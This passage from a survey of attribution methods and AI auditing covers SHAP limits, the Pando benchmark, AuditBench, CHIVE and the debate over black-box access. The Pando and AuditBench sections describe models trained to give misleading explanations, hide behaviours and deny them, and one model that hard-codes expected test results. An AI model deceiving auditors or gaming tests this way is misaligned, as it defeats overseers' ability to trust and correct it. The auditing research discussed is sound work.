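A user with a specific question can often answer it by running the model. Suppose the user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by more than 0.01, and the output cannot change faster than the feature does. If such a change occurs, the output must differ from its original value over a range of feature values at least 0.01 wide. Five runs at evenly spaced values, compared with the original output, can therefore distinguish such a feature from one that has no effect.

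The number of model runs this test needs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, a watermark covers ten pixels, and the test needs roughly 20,000 runs to detect more than 90 per cent of the models that react to it, with no false alarms. The method therefore suits questions about only a few features. Refused applicants often have a question this narrow, such as whether a lower card balance would have changed the decision, and a lender can answer it by rerunning the application with that balance.

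The impossibility theorem and the reconstruction algorithm are compatible because they assume observers with very different amounts of information. Milli and colleagues' observer knows that the network has one hidden layer and receives many gradients, at inputs they choose. The user in the theorem receives one score per feature, at one input, from a model that could be almost anything.

Scores at more inputs would distinguish the two models. At inputs of 0.9 and 1.1, the scores are 0.9 and 1.1 for model A but 1.1 and 0.9 for model B. When the baseline or population stays the same, completeness means that the scores at any input add up to the output minus a constant. Requesting SHAP scores for many inputs therefore reveals at least as much as requesting the outputs, apart from that constant. An owner who provides such scores on demand cannot rely on the theorem for protection.

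### Later replies and extensions

Switching to another score with the same properties is unlikely to help the user who has only one explanation. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar scores.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) follow Bilodeau and colleagues' suggestion to design a method for a stated task. The method ranks a language model's internal components, such as its neurons or attention heads. At each training step, it keeps a random number of the top-ranked components, replaces the others' values with values from a different input, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original output. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply, because the method learns an order, not scores with a fixed total, and directly optimises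 a goal the user chooses. The argument is sound, but the ranking is evidence only about that goal. A ranking trained to preserve an output may not show how the output responds to a small change in one component.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines how retraining a model can change the ranking of correlated features, a problem already seen with XGBoost. In its tests, two equally important correlated features swapped ranks between models nearly half the time, and neither conditional nor interventional SHAP prevented this.

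The query counts for gradients and counterfactuals also assume that the owner returns honest explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies outsiders who don't trust the owner and can check only whether the decisions and explanations they collect are consistent with one another. This check can take an extremely large number of queries when a model has many features, so people who receive individual explanations may have no practical way to tell whether the owner made them up.

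## Language models with planted rules: does access to internals help an observer?

An observer can ask a language model, unlike a scorecard or an image classifier, to explain its decisions in words. The answer may be accurate, empty or misleading. This complicates tests of open-box methods, because a researcher who looks inside a model and finds the field behind its decisions might have learned the same thing by asking. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder and presents a test that separates what a model's internals reveal from what an observer could learn by asking.

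### A hidden rule and ten examples

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small language model from Google, each to follow its own secret rule. In one of three scenarios, the model reads a description of a car and answers yes or no to whether to buy it. The other two scenarios are about choosing a film and judging whether a request breaks a policy. The car description has ten fields, of which five have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as the price. Each rule is a random decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. The team trained each copy on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it followed its rule more than 95 per cent of the time on new examples.

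A third of the copies learned to add the true reasons after each answer, a third learned to add reasons from a false rule that uses entirely different fields, and the rest learned only to answer yes or no.

The observer sees ten random descriptions with the model's answers, and may also receive one tool's output for the same ten inputs. It then predicts the model's answers to 90 other descriptions. The observer is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 reads the material and writes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to each new description. Only the tool output, if any, changes from one test to the next.

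Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Imagine a perfect observer who has the ten answers and the model's own explanation, and another who has the tool's output as well. The second can be more accurate only if the tool's output contains information about the new answers that the first observer lacks. The gain in accuracy is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I}$$

where *I* is the amount of extra information, on a scale where one evenly balanced yes-or-no answer contains about 0.69. If *I* is zero, the tool can't help, however detailed its output. That is the situation when a truthful model has already stated its whole rule. Otherwise the limit is loose: an *I* of 0.02, about 3 per cent of the information in one balanced answer, would allow a gain of up to 10 percentage points. The limit also applies only to perfect observers. A real one may overlook something in the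 ten answers, and a tool could then help just by drawing attention to it.

### Five ways to look inside

A language model represents each token of its input as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient tool measures how steeply the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" changes with each token's embedding. It then adds up the results for the tokens in each of the ten fields and ranks the fields by their totals.

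For an image classifier, a gradient-based ranking depends only on the function that the network computes. For a language model, it can also depend on the implementation, because users can submit words but not the points between them. Suppose that two models represent "new" as 0 and "used" as 1, and that the first outputs this number while the second outputs its square. Both output 0 for "new" and 1 for "used", so users cannot tell them apart by submitting text. But the first model's gradient is 1 for both words, while the second's is 0 for "new" and 2 for "used". The gradient therefore contains information that text queries cannot supply, some of which may have no bearing on the model's answers to real text.

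*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, a method for ranking a model's internal components. Activation patching does this directly. It runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measures the change in the output, so it needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each component's difference in activation between the prompts by its gradient, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Relevance patching takes the same number of passes but uses a coefficient from LRP in place of the gradient.

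Suppose a component has the value 3 for the first prompt and 0 for the second, and a later layer multiplies this value by itself. Patching in the second value changes the product from 9 to 0, a change of −9. The slope at 3 is 6, so attribution patching estimates a change of 6 × (−3) = −18. LRP's rule for products halves the slope, so RelP estimates −9, which is correct. RelP is not always exact. If the second value were 1, the true change would be −8, but attribution patching would estimate −12 and RelP would estimate −6.

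Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on sentences in which one person gives an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the outputs of the MLP layers (the blocks between attention steps) in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for the gradient estimates and 0.956 for the RelP estimates. The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention steps. RelP requires a choice of rules for each architecture and, like LRP, depends on the implementation. Zhong and colleagues use RelP to rank the ten fields in Pando by applying the same altered backward pass to the input tokens.

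The other three tools rank words or internal features, and the observer has to work out what they imply about the fields:

- **The logit lens** takes the activation at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step to it, the one that turns activations into scores for words. The result is a list of the words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.
- **A sparse autoencoder** is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature usually has a short automatic description, such as "car brands and models". The version in the main comparison ranks the features by gradient.
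- **Circuit tracing** connects similar features in a graph that runs from the input words to the output. Each link has a weight for how strongly one feature promotes or suppresses another.

One of the 720 models follows the rule "buy if the car is used" and never learned to explain itself. For a used BMW, RelP ranks the car's condition first with a score of 7.85, just ahead of the price at 6.82. The logit lens ranks "yes" first by layer 12 of 26, which shows the answer but not the reason. The top features of the sparse autoencoder at the first layer have descriptions such as "code structure and related programming concepts". When prompted for its reasons, the model produces only "yes, because".

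### How much each tool helped

The table shows how accurately the observer predicted new answers for each type of model. The last column gives an F1 score, out of 100, for how well the observer named the fields in the rule. This score is high only if the observer named most of the right fields and few wrong ones.

| Added to the ten answers | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, faithful explanation | Accuracy, misleading explanation | Naming the fields, no explanation |
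|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7 |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2 |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true, but was worse than having no extra material when they were false. Observers who read false explanations also named fields from the false rule more often than chance. An auditor usually can't tell in advance whether a model's explanations are true. RelP's accuracy stayed within one point across the three types of model because it doesn't use the explanations.

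RelP leads the ten answers alone by 3.7 to 6.4 points, and the plain gradient leads them by just under 3. These differences are small. The 90 per cent confidence intervals extend about two points either way, and the gradient's interval overlaps with that of the answers alone for every type of model. However, the gradient was ahead all three times, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The other open-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

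The results also depend on how complicated the rule is. With one-field rules, the ten answers alone gave 94.4 per cent accuracy, so there was little left to gain. RelP's lead in accuracy was about 6.5 points for rules with two or three fields and 3.6 points for rules with four. Its advantage in naming the fields kept growing, from 6.1 points for one-field rules to 22.7 points for four-field rules. To predict the answers, however, the observer also needs to know the thresholds and how the fields combine. A four-field tree has 16 leaves, so at least six of them have no example among the ten.

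In one example with a three-field rule, the average RelP scores were 14.2 for drivetrain, 12.4 for horsepower, 7.7 for colour and 6.3 for year. The three highest-scoring fields were the ones in the rule. But the observer, GPT-5.1, which had instructions to start with a simple rule, wrote one that used only drivetrain and colour and left out horsepower. With that rule, it predicted 75 per cent of new answers correctly.

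### Why gradients helped and most other tools did not

To find out what each tool measures, Zhong and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in its scores for five fields, across 80 of the car models, came from which field was scored, what value the field had, and whether the model's rule used the field. Only the last of these is informative about how the model decides.

| Scores from | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
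|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, strongest features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Fuel economy, for example, has an average RelP score of 18.1 in models whose rule uses it and 3.4 in the others. With the logit lens, price scores −0.9 when the rule uses it and −1.7 when it doesn't, while brand scores −9.5 and −9.9. Price therefore outranks brand whether or not either affects the decision. The team also measured how often a field's score is higher in a model that uses the field than in one that does not. The average was 90 per cent for RelP and 85 per cent for the gradient. It was about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, for the logit lens and all versions of the sparse autoencoder.

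Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track how the model computes its decision, while the other tools mostly show how it represents its input. This makes sense because the model has to represent the price in order to read the description, so a tool that lists what is present will find the price in every model. A gradient measures how the answer would change if the representation of the price changed.

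The evidence against sparse autoencoders is weaker than it looks in the table. The team scored a field by counting features whose descriptions mention it, so the result depends on the descriptions as well as the features. Descriptions of the features with the highest gradients almost never mentioned cars. The models may still have used those features to make the decision, with descriptions that made the features useless to the observer. The dictionary was also built before the models learned their rules. The team mixed general text into the training to try to keep the model closer to the one the dictionary describes, but this did not help. Circuit tracing was handicapped because its graphs were too large for GPT-5.1 to read, so the team had to filter and shorten them.

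Gradient rankings can mislead too, especially for a single input. Another model's rule used only fuel economy, and the model accepted cars with low mileage per gallon. For one rejected car, fuel economy scored 43.1 under RelP and the next field scored 17.0. For an accepted car with 30 miles per gallon, fuel economy scored 2.5, behind price, horsepower and year, none of which the rule uses. When the scores were averaged over all ten inputs, fuel economy ranked first by a wide margin.

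The team also used Claude Code, an AI programming agent, to improve the observer. In about 25 hours it tried 78 versions and raised accuracy by one to two points over RelP, mostly by improving the instructions and listing simple candidate rules. It rejected sparse autoencoder features, attention weights and several other signals, and found no better source of information than gradients.

### What the comparison leaves out

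One of the strongest competing methods, a program written by Zhong and colleagues, uses neither internals nor a language model. It assumes only that the rule is a decision tree. It draws 200,000 random trees, discards those that disagree with the ten answers, and takes a vote of the rest on each new input. Its accuracy was 77.1 per cent for models with no explanation. Averaged over the three types of model, it scored 77.3 per cent, compared with 77.1 for the gradient and 74.3 for GPT-5.1 with the answers alone. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped about as much as the gradient did. The result also means that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the ten answers. The gradient was still better at naming the fields, scoring 73.6 against the program's 68.0, and an auditor of a real model would rarely know the form of its rule.

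Pando also does not compare open-box rankings with black-box ones. The observer without a tool gets ten answers to random inputs and no ranking. An observer who could choose the inputs would learn much more from about the same number. With 11 queries, one for a starting description and one for each of its ten fields changed alone, that observer could identify the field in a one-field rule, as long as the change to that field crossed the rule's threshold. Zhong and colleagues leave the choice of queries to future work.

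With enough queries, an observer can find the fields a model uses without access to its internals. To decide which fields each model uses, the team gave each field 10,000 random values while holding the others fixed, and counted how often the answer changed. The answer key for the field scores therefore came from a black-box method, which took about 100,000 model runs for ten fields. In this test, gradients approximated that key well from ten inputs. Their advantage was largest with the fewest queries. With three answers instead of ten, RelP's lead grew to about 10 points for models with no explanation or a misleading one.

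The setting is also artificial because the model has only two billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and its decisions depend on a few named fields that the observer can see. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail under such favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. The argument is reasonable for the logit lens but less certain for sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries may describe behaviour from a model's original training better than a rule added later.

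### Finding a hidden behaviour

Real auditors often don't have a list of fields to choose from. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this more open task on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The team also trained the models not to admit their behaviour. The investigator, a version of Claude, questions a model at length and then makes ten guesses.

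With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three most successful tools worked through queries:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The investigator fixes the opening words of the model's answer | 51.6% |

In all three, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without these prompts, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat, so the results partly reflect good preparation as well as access. The methods also need an interface that accepts more than ordinary chat messages.

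Tools that read or alter activations had mixed results. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. For models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit overall.

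A tool can also find good evidence that the investigator fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The same tool did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of the query tools succeeded in 15.

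AuditBench tests a different skill from Pando. Its investigator has to come up with the right hypothesis, while Pando's observer is given ten candidate fields and has to identify which ones matter. Varied prompts are a natural way to generate hypotheses. None of AuditBench's tools ranks the parts of an input by gradient, so its results do not contradict Pando's.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

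In Pando and AuditBench, researchers trained the behaviour into the model. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour that arises without such training. Its system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses to real user prompts for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

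These experiments supply the questions for a test. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can also use one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about activations), or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose. For both models studied, none of the tools improved predictions over those made from the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

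The likely reason resembles Pando's explanation for the failure of the logit lens. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that the edit would change. But both were already visible in the conversation given to the predictor, and the missing information was whether one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's output included such a link for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. Hidden behaviours from narrow training are easier for such tools, because they often show up as concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt.

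CHIVE did not test gradient rankings. A gradient with respect to the words under test would directly measure their link to the behaviour, at least for small changes, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not be enough to establish causes. They also excluded tools that alter the prompt or the activations, because using these would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. They acknowledge that anyone who can query the model can make the edit and observe the result. Their test is mainly useful for checking tools that people want to use where no such experiment is possible.

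### Do auditors need more than queries?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors need a model's weights, activations and gradients, along with documents about its development. Queries cover only a tiny share of possible inputs, so an auditor can use them to find a fault but not to rule faults out. Queries also don't let an auditor examine the parts of a system separately, for instance to tell the effect of a safety filter from that of the model behind it. Casper and colleagues also consider black-box explanations of individual decisions unreliable, and list gradient-based explanations as one benefit of fuller access.

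Pando supports the point about gradients, though the gain was only a few percentage points on a small model. Tools that read activations did not reliably help predict what a model would do in Pando or CHIVE, and in AuditBench they helped with some models and did harm with others. For explaining decisions, the present evidence gives an auditor more reason to ask for gradients than for activations.

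Much of the case for access rests on uses that these tests do not cover. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, and can train a model further to see whether dangerous abilities reappear. Access might also help to show that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against this fault than any number of harmless conversations. Neither Pando nor AuditBench could check this, because every model in them had something to find. Pando suggests that a classifier's success, however, would not show that the fault is present. The logit lens gives price a high score even in models that ignore it, and a classifier could likewise read a user's politics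 from the activations of a model whose answers don't depend on them.

More access can hurt an audit, even though an auditor with full access can still send queries. In AuditBench, investigators followed false leads from their tools. Access also creates a risk for the developer, since gradients can reveal the model itself. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their tools on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, but they warn that some outputs might still allow someone to reconstruct the weights.

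*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how the system behaves, the same audit works on any model, and the risks are lower than with deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more than query access. Pando partly answers this for ranking explanations: more access is needed when queries are scarce and the model's own account may be false.

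### Ranking inputs through an API

Many people can use a language model only through an API, which accepts text and returns text. They can still rank the parts of a prompt by changing them and comparing the model's answers. A single comparison is not enough, because most language models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, measure how much a token in a prompt matters by comparing sets of answers. Their method replaces the token with another of similar meaning and collects many answers to both versions of the prompt. It converts the answers into embeddings, so that two answers with the same meaning count as similar even if the wording differs. The token matters if answers to the two prompts differ more from each other than answers to the original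 prompt differ among themselves. The method repeats this with several replacements and averages the results. In one example, it shows that a model's legal advice depends on the name of the person involved, which should be irrelevant.

With five replacements per token and 20 answers to each version, a prompt of 100 different tokens would need about 10,000 answers. The score can also understate a token's importance because the replacements are near-synonyms. Replacing "murder" with "homicide" may leave the legal advice unchanged even if the charge determines all of it.

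Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a stand-in that, once trained, can explain responses without further access to the original model. They collect prompts and responses from the model and train a second network to recognise which belong together. A third network then learns to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a chosen part of a response. Like any stand-in, it can mislead, because a sentence can match a response in topic without having influenced it. To reduce this problem, they include mismatched pieces of prompts and responses in the training. They describe the rankings as observational, not causal.

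It is also hard to tell which token ranking is best. Some tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score and measure how well the model's output survives. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that such tests favour methods that give high scores overall. If one method gives four words scores of 0.9 each, the test keeps 3.6 words on average, but if another gives one word 0.9 and the other three 0.1, it keeps 1.2. The first method may do better only because the test keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power that gives all methods the same average score. In this example, raising the first method's scores to about the 11th power lowers their average to 0.3, the same as the second's.

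They applied the corrected tests to versions of Llama and Mistral. Their own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well when the test removed the highest-scoring words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them. An auditor with only API access cannot run these tests, because they blank out embeddings inside the model.
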